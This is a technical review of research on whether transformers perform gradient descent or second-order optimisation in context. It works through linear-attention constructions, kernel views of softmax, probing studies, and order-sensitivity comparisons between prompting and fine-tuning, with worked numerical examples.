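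The measures can detect a departure from gradient descent, at least in models of this size. Layers trained on a very small, fixed set of tasks did not align with gradient descent, while layers trained on more than about 2,000 tasks aligned almost perfectly. Rescaling the tokens before attention, as standard transformers do, or replacing linear attention with a single softmax head also reduced alignment.

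### Why training favours a single step

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this result. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered the same kind of layer with normally distributed inputs and teacher weights. They proved that one step of preconditioned gradient descent, starting from zero, achieves the lowest expected loss that the layer can reach. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$ (the directions being the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), the optimal step size along that direction is

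$$a_i = \frac{N}{(N+1)\,\lambda_i + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For example, suppose each input has two numbers, with variances 4 and 1. With very many demonstrations, the step sizes approach 0.25 and 1, so the step is longer in the direction where the inputs vary less. With ten demonstrations they are about 0.20 and 0.63, and with two they are about 0.12 and 0.25. The second term in the denominator shortens the steps more when there are fewer demonstrations, and Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regulariser.

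The formula determines the preconditioner from the input distribution and the number of demonstrations $N$, so the preconditioner can't be chosen afterwards to produce a match. When all directions have variance 1, every step size is $N/(N + d + 1)$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an input, and the optimum is plain gradient descent. For ten demonstrations with ten entries each, the step size is $10/21$, and the optimal layer leaves on average 52% of the original squared error. Least squares would remove all of it, since ten noiseless examples are enough to determine ten weights.

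Ahn and colleagues also prove that a layer with the same pattern of zeros takes a preconditioned gradient step whatever matrix $A$ replaces the optimal preconditioner. The label "preconditioned gradient descent" is therefore less informative than it may seem, since it also applies to a random $A$ and to $A = -I$, which moves the small model in the direction that increases its loss. The more substantive findings are that the optimum has these zeros and that its $A$ suits the data.

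The training loss isn't convex in the layer's weights, so a proof about the optimum doesn't show that training reaches it. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the layer's weights converges to an optimum of the same form. They also report that Mahankali and colleagues characterised the optimum of a single linear attention layer for a different data distribution.

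The theorem depends on the limits of such a layer, which can multiply labels by dot products and add them up but can't invert a matrix, as solving least squares directly would require. A more capable network would have a lower loss if it used a better method, so the theorem doesn't show that training favours gradient descent in general.

After a single gradient-descent step from zero, the prediction is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this is the same as kernel smoothing, a classical method that predicts from nearby examples without fitting any weights. They consider that description too limited because it doesn't extend to several layers, where later steps work on residuals. For one layer, though, no test of the outputs can distinguish gradient descent from kernel smoothing.

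### Softmax attention as a kernel step

On the regression tasks, one softmax head performed worse than one gradient step. For a small score $s$, the softmax's exponential is approximately $1 + s$. The $s$ gives the weighting that gradient descent needs, but the 1 adds every demonstration's value regardless of its similarity to the query. A second head can remove this offset if it uses scores of the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output from the first head's, since $e^{s} - e^{-s} \approx 2s$. For $s = 0.1$, the difference is $1.105 - 0.905 = 0.200$.

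von Oswald and colleagues found a cancellation of this kind in the weights of trained two-head layers. The second head made the layer much more accurate and improved its alignment with gradient descent, but neither became as good as with linear attention.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* gives a more direct account for classification, in which the exponential is part of the algorithm instead of an error to correct. Its gradient step acts on a kernel model, which compares inputs through a similarity function. The function here is the radial basis function kernel,

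$$k(x_i, x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. If all inputs have length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x$, so the kernel is proportional to $e^{x_i \cdot x / \sigma^2}$, the same exponential as in softmax attention. Each label $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. One gradient step on cross-entropy, starting from zero, and one softmax attention layer then produce these logits:

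$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\, \frac{\sum_i y_i\, k(x_i, x)}{\sum_j k(x_j, x)}$$

The gradient step also adds the same term for every class, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Apart from this term, the two expressions are equal if the learning rate is $\eta = c\,N / \sum_j k(x_j, x)$.

With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, two demonstrations whose dot products with a query are 0.9 and 0.1 have kernel values of about 0.82 and 0.17. For a more distant query, with dot products of 0 and −0.8, the kernel values are about 0.135 and 0.027, six times smaller. At a fixed learning rate, the logits would also be six times smaller. Softmax attention gives the same logits for both queries because the implied learning rate is six times larger for the distant one.

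*Softmax ≥ Linear* calls this a context-adaptive learning rate, but it depends on the query as well as the demonstrations. In ordinary training, the learning rate can't depend on a query that comes later. The demonstrations still determine the direction of the implied update, and only its size varies with the query. The equivalence is therefore weaker than the one for linear attention, where a single step applies to every query.

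To test whether training finds this solution, the researchers used five classes and 100 examples of five numbers each. They searched for the values of $c$ and $\sigma$ that minimised the kernel step's cross-entropy loss. On individual prompts, a trained softmax layer and the kernel step had almost the same loss, entropy and probability for the correct class. Most layers learned to attend to similar examples and copy their labels, but some learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels. The main comparison concerns the more common strategy.

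A kernel step with a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the trained softmax layer, but its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident. The adaptive rate therefore seems to matter mainly for confidence. It helped little when the softmax layer had a badly chosen, fixed kernel width.

### The implicit update and actual gradient steps

The one-layer setting can also calibrate the rank-one patch that Dherin and colleagues derived. They choose weights for which the patch contains a real least-squares gradient. The MLP is a single linear layer with weights $(\omega_0, -1)$. Each demonstration has the token $(x_i, y_i)$ as its value and $(-\eta x_i, 0)$ as its key, and the query vector is $(x, 0)$. Multiplying a demonstration's value by the MLP's weights gives $\omega_0 x_i - y_i$, the error of a small model with weights $\omega_0$. The small model's starting weights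 are therefore in the MLP instead of the value matrix.

For the same demonstrations and query as before, let $\omega_0 = 0$. The loss in this version is a sum instead of an average, so the matching rate is 0.1. The demonstrations change the attention output by

$$d = -0.3\,(1, 2) - 0.6\,(2, 4) = (-1.5, -3)$$

Multiplying this by the MLP's weights $(0, -1)$ gives a change of 3 in the prediction. The attention output without the demonstrations is $(3, 0)$, so the patch is $3 \times (3, 0)/9 = (1, 0)$. Adding it to the MLP's weights moves $\omega_0$ from 0 to 1, exactly as the explicit gradient step does.

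With more than one input dimension, the match in weight space is no longer exact. If the explicit step changes $\omega_0$ by $g$, the patch changes it by

$$\frac{(g \cdot x)\, x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

which is the part of $g$ along the query. Both changes have the same effect on this query's prediction, but the cosine between them is $\lvert\cos(g, x)\rvert$. For a step of $(1, 1)$ and a query of $(1, 0)$, it is 0.71. For random directions it averages about 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. Even a layer that performs gradient descent exactly can therefore have a low cosine between its implicit and explicit weight updates.

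Dherin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of update in a trained one-layer softmax transformer. The tasks were noiseless linear regressions with two-dimensional inputs. For prompts of increasing length, they computed the patch for the query. They also fine-tuned the MLP matrix on the same examples using stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The test loss fell similarly under both procedures. They describe the two kinds of update as "highly aligned", but they only plot the cosine and don't state its value.

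Similar loss curves are weak evidence in this experiment. Two noiseless examples are normally enough to determine two weights, so many reasonable methods would become accurate as the prompt grew. A high cosine similarity would be stronger evidence, although similar inputs to the MLP could again explain part of it. Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels, or in an untrained transformer, would show how much of the similarity depends on learning the task.

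### Objections to the constructed weights

Shen and colleagues argue that the constructed weights are implausible for real language models. One of their objections is that the weights are hand-constructed, with no method for arriving at them by training. This is wrong for the single linear layer, because von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers and found the constructed weights up to scaling.

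One objection is that the projection matrix $P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$ depends on the number of demonstrations, $N$. Shen and colleagues ask how a transformer with fixed weights could have the right value for every prompt, and point out that the formula becomes infinite when $N = 0$. This objection does apply to the construction itself. If the layer in the worked example keeps its factor of 0.1 but receives each demonstration twice, the fitted weight becomes 2 and the prediction becomes 6. With four copies of each, the prediction is 12, although the demonstrations contain no new information.

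The problem affects only the size of the step. With a fixed $P$, the layer still performs gradient descent, but on the summed loss instead of the average. With no demonstrations, the sum is empty and nothing changes. Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by building the factor of $1/N$ into the layer. Softmax attention doesn't need a separate factor because its weights are already normalised.

Another objection is that the constructed matrices are mostly zeros. Shen and colleagues assume that inputs and labels have 4,096 entries each, matching the size of the token vectors in LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta. The key and query matrices would then each contain 4,096 ones among about 67 million entries, making them more than 99.99% zeros, and the value matrix would be about 75% zeros. They found far fewer weights close to zero in LLaMA-7B.

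This objection concerns only the transfer to language models, and it is weak even there. The layer's output depends on the product $W_K^{\top} W_Q$, so multiplying both matrices on the left by any rotation $R$ leaves the gradient step unchanged, because $R^{\top} R = I$. A generic rotation fills half of each matrix with nonzero entries. If a model also stores inputs and labels along rotated directions of the residual stream, the product itself will have few zeros. Counting small weights therefore can't show whether a layer implements the construction. A harder problem for the transfer is that a language model doesn't receive an input and its label in one token, so earlier layers would have to combine them.

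The last objection comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared GPT-J checkpoints between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, using eight demonstrations from each of four classification datasets. The key, query and value weights kept changing, while in-context accuracy stayed roughly the same. They conclude that in-context learning occurs for a family of weights, so proving an equivalence for one setting of the weights isn't enough.

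This is a fair criticism of any attempt to extend the existence proof to pretrained models, but not of the construction itself. Different weights can also implement the same step, since one can rotate or rescale the matrices without affecting it. The researchers measured the average change in individual weights, which can be large even if the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^{\top} W_Q$ stay the same. Tracking those products for each head across the checkpoints would show whether the weights changed in ways that affect what attention computes.

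## Matching the layers of a deeper model to optimisation steps

In the hand-built construction, one layer turns each demonstration's label into a residual, so a second layer can take another step on the remaining error. A deep model could therefore run an optimiser across its layers. One can test this by reading a prediction out of every layer and comparing the sequence with the successive estimates, or iterates, of known algorithms.

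For the earlier demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the query 3, the correct answer is 6. Gradient descent at a rate of 0.2 halves the error at every step. Iterative Newton is a faster candidate. The least-squares weight is 10/5, where 10 is the sum of inputs times labels and 5 is the sum of squared inputs. To find 1/5 without dividing, iterative Newton repeatedly replaces an estimate $M$ with $2M - 5M^2$. Starting from 0.1, $M$ becomes 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, and the small model's weight is $10M$.

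| Estimate | Gradient descent: prediction | Error | Iterative Newton: prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 0.75 | 5.625 | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 0.375 | 5.977 | 0.023 |

Only the predictions after the first two can show which algorithm a model is running. With several input dimensions, the 5 becomes a matrix $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$, which describes the curvature of the loss, and the rule becomes $M \to 2M - MSM$. Methods like this one that correct for curvature are called second-order, while plain gradient descent is first-order because it uses only the slope.

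### Reading a prediction from every layer

In the linear models of von Oswald and colleagues, every token has a label entry, and the query's entry gives the current prediction at any layer. An ordinary transformer has no fixed place for the prediction. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore froze their trained model and fitted a new linear readout for each layer to predict the label from that layer's activations.

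Fitting a readout can make a layer look more advanced than it is. If every prompt had the inputs 1 and 2, a readout that doubled the first layer's output would change the prediction from 3 to 6, making a single gradient step look like a complete solution. Such a correction is harder when inputs vary between prompts, but a readout can still correct the average step size. Fitting the same kind of readout to the iterates of each candidate algorithm would make the comparison fairer.

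One can then compare errors or implied weights. To compare errors, Fu and colleagues record the model's error after one demonstration, after two, and so on, and take the cosine between this list and the algorithm's. To compare implied weights, they keep the demonstrations fixed, collect predictions for many queries, and fit a linear function to them. A layer that predicts 4.5 for the query 3 and 6 for the query 4 has an implied weight of 1.5. With several input dimensions, comparing weights is stricter than comparing errors, because different weights can give the same prediction for one query. If the layer's predictions aren't linear in the query, the fitted weights describe only the nearest linear function.

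### The danger of choosing the step count afterwards

Fu and colleagues match each layer to the number of steps at which the candidate algorithm is most similar to it. This gives the candidate a lot of freedom. Suppose a model's layers produce the Newton predictions in the table. Gradient descent matches all four exactly, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. This holds beyond the example. After $m$ steps at rate $\alpha$ on the summed loss, gradient descent has multiplied the initial error by $(I - \alpha S)^m$. If Newton starts from $M_0 = \alpha I$, then after $k$ iterations

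$$I - M_k S = (I - \alpha S)^{2^k}$$

so its weights are the same as those of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps. A high similarity at every layer is therefore weak evidence for either algorithm. The growth in the number of steps is more informative: if each layer adds the same number, the algorithm and the model converge at the same rate, whereas if the number doubles from layer to layer, the model is converging much faster than the algorithm. One could also fix the number of steps per layer on some prompts and test it on others.

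### Evidence for a second-order method

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention on noiseless linear regression, using 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The last few layers matched the least-squares solution, to which Newton's method also converges. Gradient descent matched the later layers about as closely, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

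They also tested data with very uneven curvature. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, while the number Newton's method needs grows only with its logarithm. Half the input directions had a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and the directions were random for every prompt. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on the even data, whereas gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. The random directions are an important control because a preconditioner stored in the weights would be wrong for nearly every prompt.

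These results are good evidence about the rate of convergence but weaker evidence about the algorithm. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also matched the layers at a constant number of steps per layer. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, and *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives a construction for linear attention that needs $k + 3$. Both constructions use one layer per iteration, so neither explains how a trained layer could perform the equivalent of three iterations.

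### GD++ and the dispute over its name

In linear-attention models, the trained weights can show which update the layers perform. von Oswald and colleagues found that models with several layers usually outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they call GD++ described the models much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step on the labels and also transforms every input, including the query's:

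$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j$$

The same transformation applies to all the inputs, so the remaining labels are still a linear function of them, and the next layer can continue the regression. The transformation also evens out the curvature. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ then has curvature $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$, so at $\gamma = 0.1$ curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81. At the best single learning rate, a gradient step leaves two thirds of the error before the transformation and about a fifth after it.

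Trained models learn values of $\gamma$ that suit this purpose. In two-layer models whose layers shared weights, von Oswald and colleagues found values of 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations. More demonstrations increase the curvature of the summed loss, so $\gamma$ must be smaller. For 25 demonstrations, the learned value brought the condition number close to 1 on most tasks, while values slightly above 0.1 would have increased it sharply.

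The match held up in larger models, with some qualifications. GD++ aligned almost perfectly with a five-layer model that had separate weights in each layer, but the researchers had to tune ten values, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights had worked for one layer but usually raised the loss in this model, which the researchers attribute to the many ways of rescaling weights across layers. A 12-layer model with MLPs and four heads per layer also closely resembled 12 steps of GD++. The deeper models with separate weights matched less well far outside the training range.

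Ahn and colleagues give a partial theoretical explanation for why training finds this update. They prove that GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss when the inputs vary equally in all directions. At a critical point, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, but the weights need not be the best ones. In their experiments with three layers, the loss at such points was close to zero, which suggests that they may be optimal.

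Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, recovered the same update and argue that it isn't really gradient descent. They trained linear-attention models to fill in the missing corner of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. After pruning each layer to one head and rounding the weights, they could describe a layer with three numbers. The resulting algorithm reproduced the model's activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. This is much stronger evidence than matching predictions, because it accounts for everything the layers compute. They also prove that the number of layers the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, which is a second-order rate. (The proof uses different constants from the ones the models learned.)

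One of their objections is that gradient descent searches for a parameter, while the model has no information in training that a parameter exists. This objection is weak, because a model can represent a quantity that is never given explicitly in its training. For example, in the one-layer case, the fitted weights can be recovered from how the prediction changes with the query. Their other objection is more persuasive. The repeated transformation of the inputs works like iterative Newton and makes the method fast. Yet the update to the labels is still a gradient step, computed on the transformed inputs. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues also found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton and reaches second-order rates. For linear attention, then, the two sides mostly disagree about what to call the same update. The comparison of predictions by Fu and colleagues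 can't show whether their softmax model also uses this update.

### Probing for intermediate quantities

Another approach is to search the activations for quantities that an algorithm would have to compute. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, looked for two such quantities in a model trained on regression with four-dimensional inputs. One was the sum of inputs times labels (10 in the running example), and the other was the least-squares weight (2). For each layer, they trained a small network, called a probe, to compute each quantity from the activations. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weight around layer 12, the order in which one would calculate them.

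Probes with a hidden layer worked better than linear ones, so the model doesn't store these quantities in the simple linear form of the theoretical constructions. But a more powerful probe might do the calculation itself. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on tasks that all had the same weight vector, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes of that model recovered the sum much less accurately, which suggests that the original model had done at least part of the calculation.

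However, neither quantity identifies the algorithm. Gradient descent from zero, iterative Newton and a direct solution all use the sum of inputs times labels, and all end at or near the least-squares weight. Probing for quantities that differ between the algorithms would be more informative. In the example, these include the third weight, which is 1.75 for gradient descent and 1.875 for Newton, and the estimate $M$, which gradient descent never computes.

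Akyürek and colleagues also compared the final predictions of models of different sizes. For eight-dimensional inputs without noise, one-layer models matched one step of gradient descent best, though not closely. Models with two to four layers matched ridge regression best, and models with eight or more matched least squares best. When they added noise to the labels, the large models matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise. The algorithm that best describes a transformer's learning can therefore depend on its size and training data. These comparisons cover only final predictions, so they don't show how the deep models reached the least-squares solution.

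### Looped models and chain of thought

A looped transformer applies one layer several times with the same weights. This makes it a natural test case, since an iterative algorithm also repeats one rule. It also leaves less room for fitting, because GD++ has only one learning rate and one $\gamma$ to fit, however many times the layer runs. Von Oswald and colleagues found that with two loops, GD++ matched the trained model's predictions and loss on familiar and unfamiliar data, and that averaging the trained and constructed weights worked again. A model with ten loops also aligned very well with GD++. It was less accurate than the five-layer model with separate weights, so varying the step from layer to layer helped more than the extra steps.

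A model can also repeat its layers by writing intermediate results, as language models do when they reason in a chain of thought. Each result becomes a new token, and the next forward pass can read it. For gradient descent, one linear attention layer is enough. Suppose the latest token contains the current weight $w$. If its query vector is $(w, -1)$ and the key of each demonstration is $(x_i, y_i)$, their dot product is the error $w x_i - y_i$. With $x_i$ as the value, attention adds up the errors times the inputs, which is the gradient:

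$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

In the example, a written weight of 1 has errors of −1 and −2. The sum is $-1 - 4 = -5$, and subtracting 0.1 times this from the weight gives 1.5. The next tokens would be 1.75 and 1.875. The length of the text limits the number of steps here, rather than the depth of the model. This is also easier to test, because the iterates appear in the output and no probe is needed. But the example only shows what such a layer can express. A language model would also have to write its numbers as text with limited precision, and a model that learned to imitate worked solutions could produce a chain of thought with the right iterates.

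### Why the layers might not match plain gradient descent

A model may converge faster than plain gradient descent because it has learned about its training data. If the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt, training can store a suitable preconditioner in the weights, as in the one-layer theorem of Ahn and colleagues. With a very long context, one preconditioned step then finds the answer, so further layers don't help. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that in deep linear attention with a fixed covariance, depth helps only when the context is limited. When the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, extra depth greatly reduces the error even with unlimited context, because the model has to get its information about curvature from the prompt, which requires a solver that runs over several layers. Changing the covariance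 between prompts, as Fu and colleagues did, can therefore distinguish a stored preconditioner from a faster solver.

The architecture also affects which algorithm appears. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a single layer trained to imitate gradient descent on a classification task. The layer learns a step of normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient, even though its training targets came from ordinary gradient descent. Linear attention can't divide, but *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent performs the division in the least-squares formula implicitly, through repeated multiplication and addition. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), reports that linear attention can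 also approximate the closed-form answer. Gradient-like behaviour in these models may therefore partly reflect the operations available to them.

It is also possible that the layers aren't running an iterative solver at all. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, studied softmax models in which the demonstrations' activations stay the same at every layer. In one task, the context contained a near-exact copy of the query, and a single layer solved the task by copying its label. In a harder task, the answer was the average label of the two demonstrations most similar to the query. Here more layers helped, but only because each layer made its own prediction and the model averaged them. With $L$ layers, the squared error was

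$$C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

where $C$ is the error that the layers share and $A - C$ measures how much their errors differ. If these were 0.1 and 0.4, the error would be 0.5 with one layer, 0.2 with four and 0.15 with eight.

An error that falls with depth is therefore not enough to show that a model is optimising step by step. Peng and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed, so their main model could not have passed residuals from layer to layer. This means their result doesn't show that training prefers averaging, although they report similar scaling after relaxing some of their restrictions. Freezing the demonstrations' activations after the input, as their setup does, would be a useful intervention in other models. It wouldn't affect a model that averages independent predictions, but the stacked gradient-descent construction would repeat its first step at every layer and predict 3, 6,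 9 and 12.

### Correlated sequences and the limits of regression

Most of these experiments use independent demonstrations, whereas neighbouring pieces of real text are related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the consequences for a simplified linear-attention model. If the demonstrations are weakly correlated with each other but not with the query, $\ell$ of them are worth only

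$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1 + \rho}{k_2 + \rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise. To obtain $k_2$, one sums the squared correlations of each demonstration with every demonstration, itself included, and averages the sums. Independent demonstrations have $k_2 = 1$. With $k_2 = 3$ and $\rho = 1$, 40 demonstrations are worth 20.

If the query is also correlated with the demonstrations, the error falls, and it falls much more with softmax attention than with linear attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax attention can pick out the most informative tokens for each query. They measured accuracy and didn't test which algorithm the layers run. Their results still matter for step matching because a model that uses the query's correlation with the demonstrations may beat a regression algorithm without taking more or better steps. Researchers should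 therefore run the candidate algorithms on the same correlated prompts and include methods that rely on similarity to the query.

In language, inputs and labels also come in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them this way, a two-layer model matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the model became accurate, the first layer's output for each token began to depend strongly on the next token. They interpret this as the first layer copying each label into the token that holds its input, which leaves only the second layer for the gradient step. This worked only with softmax attention in the first layer. A model's depth is therefore at best an upper limit on how many one-layer steps it performs.

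With MLPs, the account also covers curved functions. Von Oswald and colleagues compared a transformer block on sine waves with an MLP whose last layer takes one gradient step, and the two produced similar functions before and after the step. Both networks began training from the same random weights, which makes some similarity more likely. The small model here is linear in features that the MLP computes, so a researcher must know those features to compute the iterates.

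The regression results show that training can produce iterative solvers when the tasks require them. To apply the same test to a sentiment prompt, researchers would have to specify a small model of sentiment in advance and check whether its successive updates predict the transformer's answers at each layer.

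## Checking whether prompting and gradient descent behave alike

If prompting with some demonstrations is equivalent to a gradient-descent procedure, any change to the demonstrations must affect the output of both equally. Suppose swapping two film reviews in a prompt raises the probability of "Positive" from 0.6 to 0.8. An equivalent procedure must then give 0.6 after training in the original order and 0.8 after training in the swapped order. Shen and colleagues prove this for order by subtracting the equality for one order from the equality for the other, and the same proof works for relabelling, repeating or adding a demonstration. It also works for approximate equivalence: if the two outputs never differ by more than 0.05, the effects of a change on them can't differ by more than 0.1.

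A larger difference in outputs refutes the equivalence between prompting and gradient descent, whatever happens inside the model. Because the test uses only outputs, researchers can run it even on models whose activations they can't access.

### The argument from order

Reordering the examples doesn't change a full-batch gradient descent update, but it can change a prompted model's answers. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in 15 language models. For each dataset they drew ten sets of demonstrations, arranged each set in ten orders, and scored every prompt on 500 test questions. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when they reordered the same demonstrations and 2.3 points when they chose different ones. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, both figures were about 2.7 points with eight demonstrations.

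Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither gradient descent on the transformer's own weights nor gradient descent on a small model encoded in its activations. The first conclusion holds for full-batch gradient descent, but the second doesn't follow, because a transformer built to run batch gradient descent can become sensitive to the order of its examples just by using the attention that language models use.

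*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, a stack of layers performs batch gradient descent if all the demonstrations can attend to each other. Language models use causal attention, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. The first demonstration's residual therefore reflects a small model fitted to that demonstration alone, and later layers pass this bias on to the query.

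The earlier demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a query of 3, give these predictions:

| Layers | Full attention, either order | Causal, (1, 2) first | Causal, (2, 2) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Two | 2.7 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Very many | 3.6 | 3 | 6 |

With one layer, the order of the demonstrations has no effect, since the query attends to all of them and none has changed yet. With very many layers, full attention reaches the least-squares answer, while causal attention fits the last demonstration exactly. Ding and colleagues prove that the limit under causal attention follows online gradient descent, in which each new demonstration corrects the weights fitted to the earlier ones. This limit is not guaranteed to approach the least-squares answer, even with unlimited demonstrations.

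Order sensitivity rules out batch gradient descent as a description of the model's answers, but the layers may still apply the weights of a gradient step. A better test of the batch version would use a model in which all the demonstrations can attend to one another. Any remaining order effect would have to come from position information.

### How large the order effect is

Online gradient descent also depends on the order of the examples, so the comparison has to be quantitative. Shen and colleagues put eight AG News demonstrations in ten random orders and recorded the probability LLaMA-7B gave every token in its vocabulary. They then fine-tuned the model on the same ten sequences with full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which updates on one example or a small batch at a time) and Adam, at four learning rates. Their score is the standard deviation of each token's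 probability across the ten orders, summed over the vocabulary.

Prompting was much more sensitive to order than any of the three optimisers, and the optimisers became less sensitive as training went on. The gap also appeared when the researchers updated only one layer's value matrix, changed the batch size, or tested two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J. They conclude that in-context learning is unlikely to be equivalent even to these variants of gradient descent.

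The training schedule weakens this conclusion. Shen and colleagues measured sensitivity only every 20 passes, whereas Dai and colleagues had claimed that prompting resembles a single pass. In a linear model that can fit every example exactly, repeated passes lead to the same weights whatever the order of the examples, if the learning rate is small enough. A language model can easily fit eight labels, so much of the order effect may have disappeared before the first measurement.

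The size of the order effect also depends on the learning rate. In the one-weight example, a single pass at a rate of 0.2 gives a prediction of 2.64 or 3.12 depending on the order, a difference of 17% of their average. At a rate of 0.02, the predictions are about 0.350 and 0.355, and the difference is 1.4%. For small steps, the order effect grows with the square of the learning rate, while the total change grows in proportion to it. A fair comparison would use one pass at a rate that changes the answers as much as the prompt does.

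If prompting is equivalent to online gradient descent, the same example orders should favour the same answers in both, so equal sensitivity to order isn't enough. To test this, one could take two orders, measure how switching between them changes the answer to each of several hundred queries, and correlate these changes between the two methods. A correlation near zero would be better evidence against equivalence than a difference in how much the answers vary overall.

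The effect of demonstration order also depends on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that with many demonstrations, order made little difference on tasks that need no reasoning. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations included worked solutions, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of demonstrations grew. The paper takes this as a sign that the model learns from the worked solutions. This reading is compatible with Shen and colleagues' use of order sensitivity as evidence against batch gradient descent, because a learner that takes examples one at a time depends on their order.

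### Comparing the predicted words

Shen and colleagues also compared the answers directly on four datasets: AG News, the film-review set SST-2, and CB and RTE, where the task is to judge whether one text follows from another. LLaMA-7B received one, two, four or eight demonstrations, either in the prompt or as training data for 200 passes. Training updated either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, which was a middle layer (16 to 20) or a late one (29 to 32).

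They used three measures. Accuracy counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. Token overlap was the share of the ten most probable tokens that two output distributions had in common. The third measure was a variant of cosine similarity, calculated on the set $O$ of shared tokens:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in O} p_1(t)\, p_2(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in O} p_1(t)^2 \,\sum_{t \in O} p_2(t)^2 \,(10 - |O|)}}$$

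If all ten tokens match, the factor $10 - |O|$ becomes 1.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. The baseline for the last two was a pair of prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. These prompts matched each other better than either matched the fine-tuned models. On AG News, the gap changed little between models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Some of this gap may be due to the measures, because very unlikely tokens can lower both scores a great deal. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning both give "Positive" a probability of 0.97 but share only four of their ten most probable tokens. They agree on the answer and on where almost all of the probability goes, yet the overlap is 0.4 and the cosine variant can't exceed $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41.

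Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other, and the results reveal a more serious problem. Apart from checkpoints early in training, most pairs with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had low scores. Two runs of gradient descent can therefore fail the same test as prompting. A low score shows that prompting doesn't match gradient descent at the chosen settings, but gives little reason to think that prompting isn't gradient descent at all.

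With one demonstration, prompting was about as accurate as one of the gradient-descent variants on every dataset. Shen and colleagues give good reasons not to conclude that the two methods behave alike: the variant with similar accuracy differed between datasets, the output distributions still differed, and a second demonstration usually helped prompting much more than fine-tuning.

### Whether 200 passes is a fair opponent

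Fine-tuning on eight examples gave poor results, and performance rose considerably with 512:

| Dataset | Accuracy with 8 examples | Accuracy with 512 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| CB | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| RTE | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning with 512 examples performed about as well as prompting with far fewer. They attribute the poor results of fine-tuning with eight examples to overfitting, and suggest that a prompted model may identify the task and use what it has already learned about it.

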